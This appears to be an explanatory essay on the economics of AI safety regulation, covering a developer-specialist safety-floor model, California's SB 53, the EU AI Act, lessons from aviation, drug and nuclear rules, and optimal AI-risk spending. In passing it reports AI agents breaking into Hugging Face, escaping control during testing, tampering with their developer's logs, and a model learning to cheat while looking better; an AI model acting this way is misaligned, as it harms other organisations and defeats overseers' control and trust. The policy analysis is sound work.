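Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead is big enough for reasonable precautions. But if the lead is only a few months, as Abiri's figures suggest, the two countries are closer to the equal rivals in the model, and the United States would gain much less by slowing down alone.

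An agreement would also need a way to detect secret research. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them contain an accident. But a country racing in secret might have no incident to report until it was far ahead.

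## Rules that help the firms they bind, and rules that backfire

A government can bind companies to a common rule, though it can't bind rival countries, and companies sometimes ask to be bound. OpenAI once opposed SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked the state to make the law stricter, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

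OpenAI may have wanted good publicity, but a firm can also profit from a rule that constrains it if the rule acts as a commitment device, making a promise costly to break. A firm may be willing to spend more on safety only if others do too, and when firms can't trust each other's promises, they all spend less. In the milder two-lab game, a rule that made both labs careful would raise each lab's payoff from 25 to 45. A rule can have the same effect on two firms that aren't rivals, such as a company that develops an AI model and another that builds a product on it.

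### A developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model such a pair. G, a general developer, brings a model to a safety level of b₀ at a cost of b₀². D, a specialist, adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and raises its safety to b₁ at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)². Because of the squares, each extra unit of safety costs a firm more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, so suppose that revenue is 4 × b₁. In the paper the firms bargain over the revenue, but an equal split keeps the arithmetic simple:

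G's profit = 2b₁ − b₀²

D's profit = 2b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

D moves last, so G has to predict what D will do. Each unit of safety brings D 2 in revenue. Once D has added an amount *x*, further safety costs it 2*x* per unit, so it stops at *x* = 1, however much G has added. G's profit is therefore 2(b₀ + 1) − b₀², which is highest when b₀ is 1. The product ends up with a safety level of 2, and each firm earns 4 − 1 = 3.

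Both firms could earn more. A unit of safety brings in 4 in total, but the firm that pays for it gets only 2. Suppose each firm promises to add 1.2 units instead of 1. If both kept their promises, safety would rise to 2.4 and each would earn 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36. But if G adds 1.2, D can earn 3.40 by adding only 1, which leaves G with 2.96. G expects this and doesn't add the extra 0.2 either, so both firms earn less than if they had kept their promises, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

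### A floor on one firm or on both

Suppose a regulator now requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least 1.8 and holds D alone responsible. Safety falls from 2, the level the firms already reached, to 1.8, because G can now do nothing and leave all the work to D. D will meet the requirement by itself because it earns 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36 by doing so and nothing if it leaves the market. G earns 3.6 without spending anything, so it prefers this to the 3 it earned before.

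Any floor on D between 1.5 and 2 backfires like this. At 1.5, G earns 3 by doing nothing, the same as with no rule. Below 1.5, G prefers to carry on as before, and the floor has no effect. Above 2, D would lose money if it did all the work, so G does just enough to keep D in the market. A floor of 2.4 on D alone makes the product safer, but it leaves D with no profit and raises G's to 4.76, and the two firms together earn less than with no rule.

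| Floors | G adds | D adds | Final safety | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 on D | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 on D | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 on G | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.40 |
| 1.2 on G, 2.4 on D | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |
| 2 on G, 4 on D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With floors of 1.2 on G and 2.4 on the finished product, neither firm can go back on its promise. Safety rises by 0.4 and each firm earns 0.36 more, so the rule is a Pareto improvement for both. Together they would pay up to 0.72 to have it. This could explain why some firms call for regulation.

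The table is also a reason to be cautious about which regulation firms call for. G would gain from floors on both firms, but it gains more from a high floor on D alone. A general developer that asks governments to regulate the uses of AI but not the models may sincerely believe that the danger lies in the uses, but it would also benefit from having its customers do the safety work.

### Adding performance and bargaining

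Neither result depends on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs rise with the square of effort, then for any fixed split that gives both firms some of the revenue, some floor on D just below the unregulated level will backfire. They also prove that small, matched increases in what the law requires of both firms leave both better off. Floors on D backfire over a wider range, and do more damage, when G gets a larger share of the revenue.

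Bargaining changes who gains, but a weak safety floor can still lower safety. In one of the paper's examples, the firms choose the revenue split that gives the highest combined profit, and the regulator sets a floor for D 2% below the unregulated safety level. G's share of the revenue rises from 50% to about 88%. G then has to do half the work to keep D in the market, but safety still falls to the floor and D makes no profit.

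The paper has no general proof for firms that also choose how much to invest in performance. Instead, Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 cases by computer. Under each of the three bargaining rules they tried, they found both regulations that help the firms they bind and regulations that backfire. The cases all vary the floors and the revenue split within a single market, where safety work doesn't change the cost of performance.

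In further tests, work on safety affected the cost of performance, and vice versa. When each made the other cheaper, firms subject to a safety floor exceeded it. When each made the other more expensive, firms generally invested less in both, and sometimes one firm handled safety while the other handled performance. So a safety floor is more likely to reduce performance where the safety tax is high.

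The paper doesn't test its predictions on real firms, and it leaves out rivals and bystanders. If several developers competed for D's business, one that did no safety work might lose it to another that did more, which would make backfiring less likely. The other result, that both firms gain from higher floors, depends on customers paying for extra safety. If the danger were only to bystanders and customers would pay nothing to reduce it, the same floors would lower both firms' profits, and neither would ask for them.

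### What the regulator has to get right

A floor can be too high as well as too low. In the example, both firms do best with floors of 2 and 4. At 3 and 6, each earns 12 − 9 = 3, no more than without a rule, and beyond 4 and 8 they would be better off leaving the market. To set the floors well, a regulator needs to know the firms' costs and how much customers value safety. Amodei, who wants binding rules, acknowledges the old objection that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated economic trade-offs.

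The regulator also has to measure safety. Suppose the official test overstates it by 0.5 at both stages. With floors of 1.2 and 2.4, G stops at a true safety level of 0.7 and D at 1.9. The product is then less safe than it would have been with no rule, even though the rule binds both firms and both pass the test.

The European Union has struggled to specify what a safe system must do. Its AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows official technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers how a company manages quality, which is easier to check than how its AI will behave. The rest were still in development, and the EU had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

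A floor on something visible can also draw effort away from something that matters more. Suppose a developer has ten safety researchers. Five improve how reliably its model refuses dangerous requests and five look for signs of sabotage, but the regulator can score only the refusals. If meeting a new floor on refusals takes eight people and the developer doesn't hire more, only two will be left to look for sabotage. The official score will go up whether or not the model is safer. Developers can also train for the test, and Google's accidental penalty shows how a model can learn to look better while it cheats more.

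Enforcement matters most for G. With floors of 1.2 for G and 2.4 for D, D would gain only 0.04 by breaking its floor, while G would gain 1.40 by breaking its own if the regulator still held D to 2.4. If the fine for a breach were 10, the regulator would have to catch at least 14% of G's breaches but only 0.4% of D's. If G is abroad and the regulator can't reach it, the rule is again a floor on D alone, and D does nearly all the work and earns nothing.

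### Making firms pay for harm

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, doesn't require a regulator to choose a safety level in advance. Suppose the product in the same example also does expected harm of 4 − b₁ to outsiders. With no rule, safety and expected harm are both 2. If D alone has to pay for the harm, each unit of safety is worth 3 to D instead of 2, so D contributes 1.5 units. G still contributes 1, because contributing less wouldn't make D contribute more. Safety rises to 2.5 and expected harm falls to 1.5.

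So in this example, liability on D alone doesn't backfire the way a weak floor does. Outsiders gain 2 because D now compensates them fully, G gains 1 from the extra revenue, and D loses 1.75. The net gain of 1.25 makes the change positive-sum, but it isn't a Pareto improvement, and D would oppose it.

Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. A startup with $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage can pay only 1% of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. A big enough catastrophe might leave no court to award damages. Victims also have to find out who harmed them and prove it.

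California's case against OpenAI is an early test. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This is the economic case for liability. But the state is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares). Constantin reports that the break-in fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement.

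The fines would be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the about 700 agents that attacked, the fines would total $3.5 million. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which could cost the company far more.

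SB 53 does little to make developers pay victims. Lawmakers removed liability provisions from the bill during a period of industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The law firm Steptoe explains that only the attorney general can enforce most of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but a company in Hugging Face's position can't use the law to recover its losses.

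### Making firms disclose

Disclosure rules are less demanding for a regulator than minimum safety standards. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report the results of their risk assessments, and tell the state about serious incidents. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law's rationale as letting companies design their own precautions while giving government a way to check their claims and producing evidence for later laws.

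Many leading developers already published much of this information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a developer can comply by including it in the model cards (documents describing a new model) that it already produces. The law changes little for such a developer at first, but it works as a commitment device by making it harder for any developer to stop publishing. If one stopped releasing its test results to save time or avoid embarrassment, its rivals would have a reason to stop as well.

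Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions without any check that they have made anything safer. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and prohibited some deployments, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Brookings is more positive about SB 53 because developers have to update their frameworks every year and send regulators a summary every quarter. Brookings also thinks the law's definition of catastrophic risk gives courts a standard of care to apply.

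A developer that discloses every incident may look more dangerous than one that discloses only some. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. A rival that had 40 incidents and disclosed them all would have looked worse than OpenAI to customers comparing published counts. Mandatory reporting helps only if hiding an incident hurts a developer more than revealing it, and SB 53's maximum penalty is about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic this year.

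The amendments OpenAI wants would extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but, on a literal reading, not agents that tampered only with their own developer's logs, even though such tampering could be an early sign of the same problem.

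California has also begun to set up checks on what companies claim. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed in September. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI, and the other creates a register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. A software trade group opposed them because California would have its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed.

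### Whom the current laws bind

In the model's terms, SB 53 binds G. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, models using very large amounts of computing power. It only indirectly affects companies that use those models. Mondaq suggests, for example, that these companies might write a duty to share safety documents into their contracts with developers. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

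Other California laws bind D and its customers. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists several that Newsom signed in September. They bar employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire someone, and they make companies that build AI tools for clinical decisions take reasonable steps against any bias they know about or could predict.

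The EU's AI Act binds both sides, but not yet equally. The dates are those in the European Parliament briefing:

| Law | Developers of general models (G) | Those who adapt or deploy them (D) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Most high-risk uses from December 2027, AI built into regulated products from August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No direct duties |
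| California's September 2026 laws | Few direct duties | Rules for employers, clinical tools and other specific uses |

The EU postponed its high-risk rules this year, partly because the standards weren't ready. When the rules do apply, a company that uses someone else's model will have the same duties as the provider of an AI system if it sells the system under its own name, changes it substantially, or turns it to a high-risk use, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

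The delay means Europe is regulating G before most of D. In the worked example this is the safer order, because a floor on G alone can't reduce safety unless it is high enough to drive G out of the market. But the comparison is loose, because the laws in both places mostly require companies to assess, document and report risks, and seldom set a measurable minimum level of safety.

A rule also backfires only if D can make up for what G leaves undone. That is plausible for a medical chatbot's accuracy, since a specialist can train the model further on medical records. But a hospital can't do much about a model's willingness to help build a biological weapon, or about agents that escape while their developer is still testing them. It couldn't practically comply with a rule that held it alone responsible for these dangers, so the duty has to fall on the developer.

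Congress may soon change who regulates AI. A House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also override state laws. In return, it would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models. A national rule like this would be harder for developers to escape by moving to another state. But if it replaced state rules before federal officials could test models reliably, developers might face fewer checks in the meantime than they do now.

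## What safety rules have cost and saved in practice

Most AI laws are too new to judge by their results. Aviation, medicines, nuclear power and data protection have had strict rules for longer, so researchers have estimated what some of those rules cost and what they prevented. Each estimate requires working out what would have happened without the rule, which is difficult.

### Aviation

Air travel became much safer under strict regulation while the industry kept growing. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 750,000 boardings between 1978 and 1987, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to figures reported by MIT News. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) found in *Airline safety* that flying has become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s and is now 39 times safer than in 1968–77. With that reduction in risk, ten times as many people could fly as in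 1968–77 with about a quarter as many deaths.

The United States improved even faster. In the late 1990s its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set a goal of cutting the fatality rate on scheduled passenger flights to 80% below its 1994–96 level by 2007. Barnett (2019) reports that the risk of death per boarding fell by 98%, from 1 in 2.2 million to 1 in 127 million in 2007–15. Halving the risk every decade would have cut it by only about two-thirds over the same period.

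Meeting a target doesn't prove that the regulator caused the improvement. The years 1994–96 included several major crashes, so the rate would probably have fallen anyway, and when deaths are this rare, a single crash can change it a lot. Aircraft and training also improved, and airlines have reason to prevent crashes even without a law.

Comparing countries gives limited evidence of whether strict rules made flying safer. In Barnett's figures for 2008–15, the risk per boarding was 1 in 20 million in rich countries and 1 in 1 million in the least developed ones. Airlines everywhere buy large jets from the same few manufacturers, so better aircraft are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Stricter oversight may explain some of it, but rich countries also have better airports and more money for maintenance, and the figures can't separate these causes. They support the claim that an industry can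 grow under strict rules more strongly than the claim that the rules made it safe.

### Drug approval

The evidence on medicines is less favorable to regulation. Before 1962, American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to block it. Amendments passed that year also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and put clinical trials under FDA control.

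Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how the 1962 US drug amendments affected the number of new drugs. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict that number from the size of the market and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new chemical compounds per year after 1962, close to the earlier average, but companies introduced only about 16.

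Fewer new drugs would have been a good thing if the missing ones didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors, sales of a new drug would have dropped once they had some experience of it. He found little sign of this before 1962, so he concluded that the law had mostly kept useful drugs off the market. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, gives the yearly totals:

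| Effect of the 1962 amendments | Gain or loss to consumers |
|---|---|
| Less money wasted on ineffective drugs | +$100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | −$300 million to −$400 million |
| Weaker competition between drugs | −$50 million |
| Net effect | −$250 million to −$350 million |

Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

The FDA objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before the 1962 amendments. The number of new compounds had indeed fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, but Peltzman's model accounted for nearly all of that fall and predicted a recovery that never came. A comparison with Britain also supports Peltzman. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

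A better objection was that the quality of drugs matters more than their number. The FDA said the rate of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, though Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. He also measured value by what doctors prescribed, and his critics in the Senate thought many doctors prescribed badly.

One of Peltzman's own checks is more favorable to the law than his conclusion. He used the American Medical Association's evaluations to count drugs that might be ineffective or no better than cheaper ones. They made up 16 of the 80 drugs evaluated from 1960 to 1962, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964 to 1970. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so Peltzman didn't accept it as proof of an improvement, but it isn't good evidence that nothing improved either.

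The 1973 paper also left out safety. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked it under the old law. But its manufacturer had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised trials. About 20,000 Americans took the drug, and Seidman reports that ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The 1962 controls on trials directly addressed this problem. In separate work, Peltzman tried to weigh occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major treatments, and concluded that faster approval would be worth some extra risk. His estimate was highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters or breakthroughs to expect.

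Later research could study a clearer change, a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that the median review took 26.6 months before the law and 9.9 months in the most recent period the paper covers, which ends in 2022.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs through faster reviews was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than 56,000 years, assuming that faster reviews were to blame for every drug later withdrawn as unsafe and that none of those drugs had helped anyone. The estimated gain is less solid than it sounds because they converted economic benefits into years of life rather than counting patients who survived. The upper limit on the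 loss also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

Deadlines may also have led the FDA to approve less safe drugs. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard examined approvals since 1950 and found that the agency had begun to approve many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reported that those drugs were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved in the months after a deadline. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Haste is a plausible explanation, though those applications may have differed in other ways.

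The two findings are compatible, because reviews can be much faster on average and save lives overall even if the decisions made in the final weeks before a deadline are worse. A government that sets a deadline for testing AI models could expect the same problem, especially if it doesn't give the testers more staff.

### Nuclear power

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear reactors. Closing them removed the risk of an accident there, but the country still needed electricity.

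Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how other power plants would have operated if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. World Nuclear News, an industry news service, puts the toll at 1,100 extra deaths a year in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

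The total depends heavily on assumptions such as the value placed on each death, which is about $7.6 million if pollution deaths account for $8.4 billion of the cost. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) estimate a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, but they still conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

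As a rough calculation, suppose an accident would cost €300 billion. For the closures to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year, they would have to lower the yearly chance of an accident by 1 to 2.7 percentage points. A reduction of 2.7 points would mean that, without the closures, Germany could have expected an accident about every 37 years.

The result applies to a country that replaced its reactors with coal. If wind farms had replaced the reactors immediately, the switch would have caused few pollution deaths. Likewise, how many deaths a rule causes by delaying a new reactor depends on what produces the electricity in the meantime.

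### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison for AI regulation because it regulates software. It requires app developers to get permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let users see, correct or erase their data.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

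The main criticism is that the study had no control group. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Apple's App Store lost only about a tenth of its apps after GDPR, and had already lost nearly as many before it. Google, unlike Apple, was removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. Some developers may have left early to avoid the new rules, but the loss of so many apps in one day looks more like Google removing them. Downloads also rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

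Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes, but thought the changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. The Oxford response is more convincing on this point, but less conclusive about new apps. It suggests that changes to Google's review and search systems could have discouraged new apps, but does not show how much they did.

GDPR also made European apps less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the app study. Janßen and colleagues don't settle how much this gain in privacy was worth, so their estimate of the loss to consumers doesn't show whether GDPR was a net loss. A count of missing apps doesn't show this either, since losing a flashlight app that sold its users' locations might leave people better off.

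### Can rules make firms more innovative?

Around 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) explains that almost all economists had believed the opposite. They reasoned that a company would already be cutting pollution if it could do so at a profit, so a rule that restricted its choices could only cost it money.

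The Porter hypothesis has a weak version, that rules lead to innovation, and a strong one, that they make firms more productive. Suppose a rule costs a factory $10 million and leads it to invent a cleaner process. If the process saves $4 million, the factory is still $6 million worse off, so only the weak version is true. If it saves $12 million, the factory is $2 million better off and both versions are true.

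Reviews haven't settled whether innovation repays the cost of environmental regulation. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined 103 publications in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* and noted how little agreement there was. The OECD calls the evidence inconclusive, with results that differ between studies of firms, industries and countries. One possible reason is that a rule can hurt most existing firms and still raise an industry's productivity, if the least efficient firms close and better ones replace them. But if the rule also keeps new firms out, weaker competition could lower productivity.

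The quality of the regulator also matters. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studies a 2015 reform in China that aimed to clear a backlog of drug applications and cut waiting times, and treats it as a case of better regulation encouraging innovation. This is easier to believe than the strong Porter hypothesis, because companies plainly benefit from shorter waits.

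In Laufer and colleagues' model of a developer and a specialist, the firms already know which safety work would be profitable but can't trust each other to do it. A rule can raise their profits by acting as a commitment device, without leading to any new discovery. In Porter's account, a rule raises profits by leading firms to discover something they had overlooked. An AI developer might benefit in either way.

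Anthropic's filters fit the weak version fairly well, although no law required them. The company first accepted a large increase in computing costs, then found a much cheaper design. A rule requiring a particular type of filter could have prevented that saving.

### What AI laws cost

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing the technical documentation that the AI Act requires from small and medium-sized companies and those slightly larger. It expected this to save them at least €225 million a year, Eunews (2025) reported. If so, the original requirements would have cost these companies at least that much. The total cost of the AI Act must be higher, because the figure leaves out large developers and any work that the smaller companies still have to do.

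The burden on each company depends on how many companies would share the €225 million saving. The average is €22,500 each across 10,000 companies, which might matter to a startup, but only €2,250 across 100,000.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, up to €5 billion saved in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers a wider package of changes to digital rules, so it shouldn't be read as the cost of regulating AI. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission's savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided, and says the proposals lack a full assessment of their effects. This is a serious weakness, because an estimate that counts only saved paperwork will make almost any cut to regulation look worthwhile.

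*Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) describes a provisional agreement that gave companies more time to comply, but also strengthened the EU's AI Office and banned more practices involving AI-generated content. A full estimate of the agreement's effects would have to include the cost of the new powers and bans and the harm they might prevent.

The cost of California's AI rules is hard to separate from the cost of its other rules. Since January 2026, businesses covered by the state's privacy law have faced new duties on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the official economic assessment, prepared for the state's privacy agency more than a year before those duties began, so it is a forecast. A total for the whole package would overstate the cost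 of regulating AI, because a company needs to secure its customers' data whether or not it uses AI.

The cost of a rule is only what companies spend because of it, so it would be wrong to count all of frontier developers' spending on safety testing as a cost of SB 53.

None of these figures measures how a law has affected AI releases, investment or accidents. Most of the EU's high-risk rules haven't taken effect, so no outcome data can exist for them yet, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. SB 53's effect on accidents will be hard to measure even later, because a law that makes companies report incidents can increase the number recorded while reducing the number that happen. The break-in at Hugging Face provides little evidence of how well SB 53's disclosure rules work, because they didn't cover it.

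Release dates might be easier to study. If a company launches a model in the United States three months before Europe, researchers can measure the delay, but they would still have to find out whether the AI Act, privacy law or a shortage of computing power caused it.

### What carries over to AI

The fixed costs of regulation will probably affect AI much as they affected drugs. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for one in 1968. A company can recover the cost of such an application from a drug that millions of people take, but perhaps not from one for a rare disease. Similarly, a costly approval process for medical AI might have little effect on a popular chatbot while ending work on a tool for a few hundred patients.

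AI regulators may also face the same lopsided pressure as the FDA. People injured by a drug can testify before Congress, but those who died because a drug arrived too late usually can't be identified. An FDA commissioner said in the 1970s that the agency couldn't find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. An official with the power to block AI models would likewise get more blame for allowing one that caused a disaster than for blocking one that would have discovered a treatment. Accelerationists are right to worry about this, but the German study suggests a partial remedy, estimating the deaths from both allowing and blocking a model before deciding.

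When a plane crashes, investigators can find the fault and regulators can make every airline fix it. AI developers could likewise share what they learn from their smaller failures, such as a deleted database or an escaped agent, and a fix might reach millions of users much faster than a new part reaches an airline's fleet. But developers replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next.

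Thalidomide led to a stricter drug law because governments could still respond after the disaster. They might not be able to respond after a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity. Rules against the worst AI dangers therefore have to work before the first disaster, so regulators must write them without the kind of accident evidence that made aviation safer.

It would also be hard to tell whether such rules were working. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding one for ten years rises from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the rule had worked. Regulators would have to rely on tests, near misses and estimates of the risk. Because reactors had been running for decades, Jarvis and colleagues could be fairly confident that Germany's closures cost more than they saved. Nobody has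 a comparable record for AI systems that can do most of their own research.

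## How much safety spending is worth its cost

Economists can estimate how much it is worth paying to remove a risk even if the harm has never happened. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death from road accidents and air pollution. Applying the same price to AI could justify far more safety spending than there is today, provided the spending reduces the risk.

### The value of a statistical life

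People often trade money against small risks. Some buy smoke alarms, and others accept higher pay to service nuclear reactors. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain that US agencies estimate what people will pay for safety mainly from the extra wages in risky jobs.

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. It measures what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, not the price of a particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

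Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's US output per head (about $85,000). But the benefit lasts for the rest of a person's life, so it makes sense to spread the amount out. Over twenty years it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per head. People would pay at most this much to remove the whole risk, and half as much to remove half of it.

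Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison is only suggestive, since Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

### Jones's rule

In Jones's model, a person divides income between consumption, *c*, and safety spending, *x*. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. If people survive, the rest of life is worth *V* in today's terms. The best choice maximises

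u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

where u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings. At the best choice, one more dollar does as much good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is the satisfaction from another dollar of consumption. The right side is how much another dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, times the value of the rest of life. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

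x / c = η × δ × V / (c × u′(c))

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Average US consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

With a responsiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, safety spending should be 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of consumption. A responsiveness of 0.01 is modest, since doubling the safety budget would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%.

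### The full model

The responsiveness changes as spending grows, so Jones also specifies a curve for the risk. If *Y* is total safety spending, measured in years' worth of GDP, the curve is

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^Y

The starting risk is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The first year's worth of GDP spent on safety eliminates a share ξ of the removable part.

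Jones sets the starting risk at 1% and both φ and ξ at 0.5. Spending a whole year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount would bring it below 0.5%. The danger arrives after ten years of spending. These are some of the results:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
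| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| First year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

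It is zero when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × W < 1

where *T* is the number of years of spending and *W* is the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk or the effectiveness of spending were five times lower, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be nothing. The zeros therefore come from low risks combined with spending that does little to reduce them.

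### A problem with the large figures

The baseline result fails the simple test Jones began with. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 each year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing all the removable risk would be worth only $50,000.

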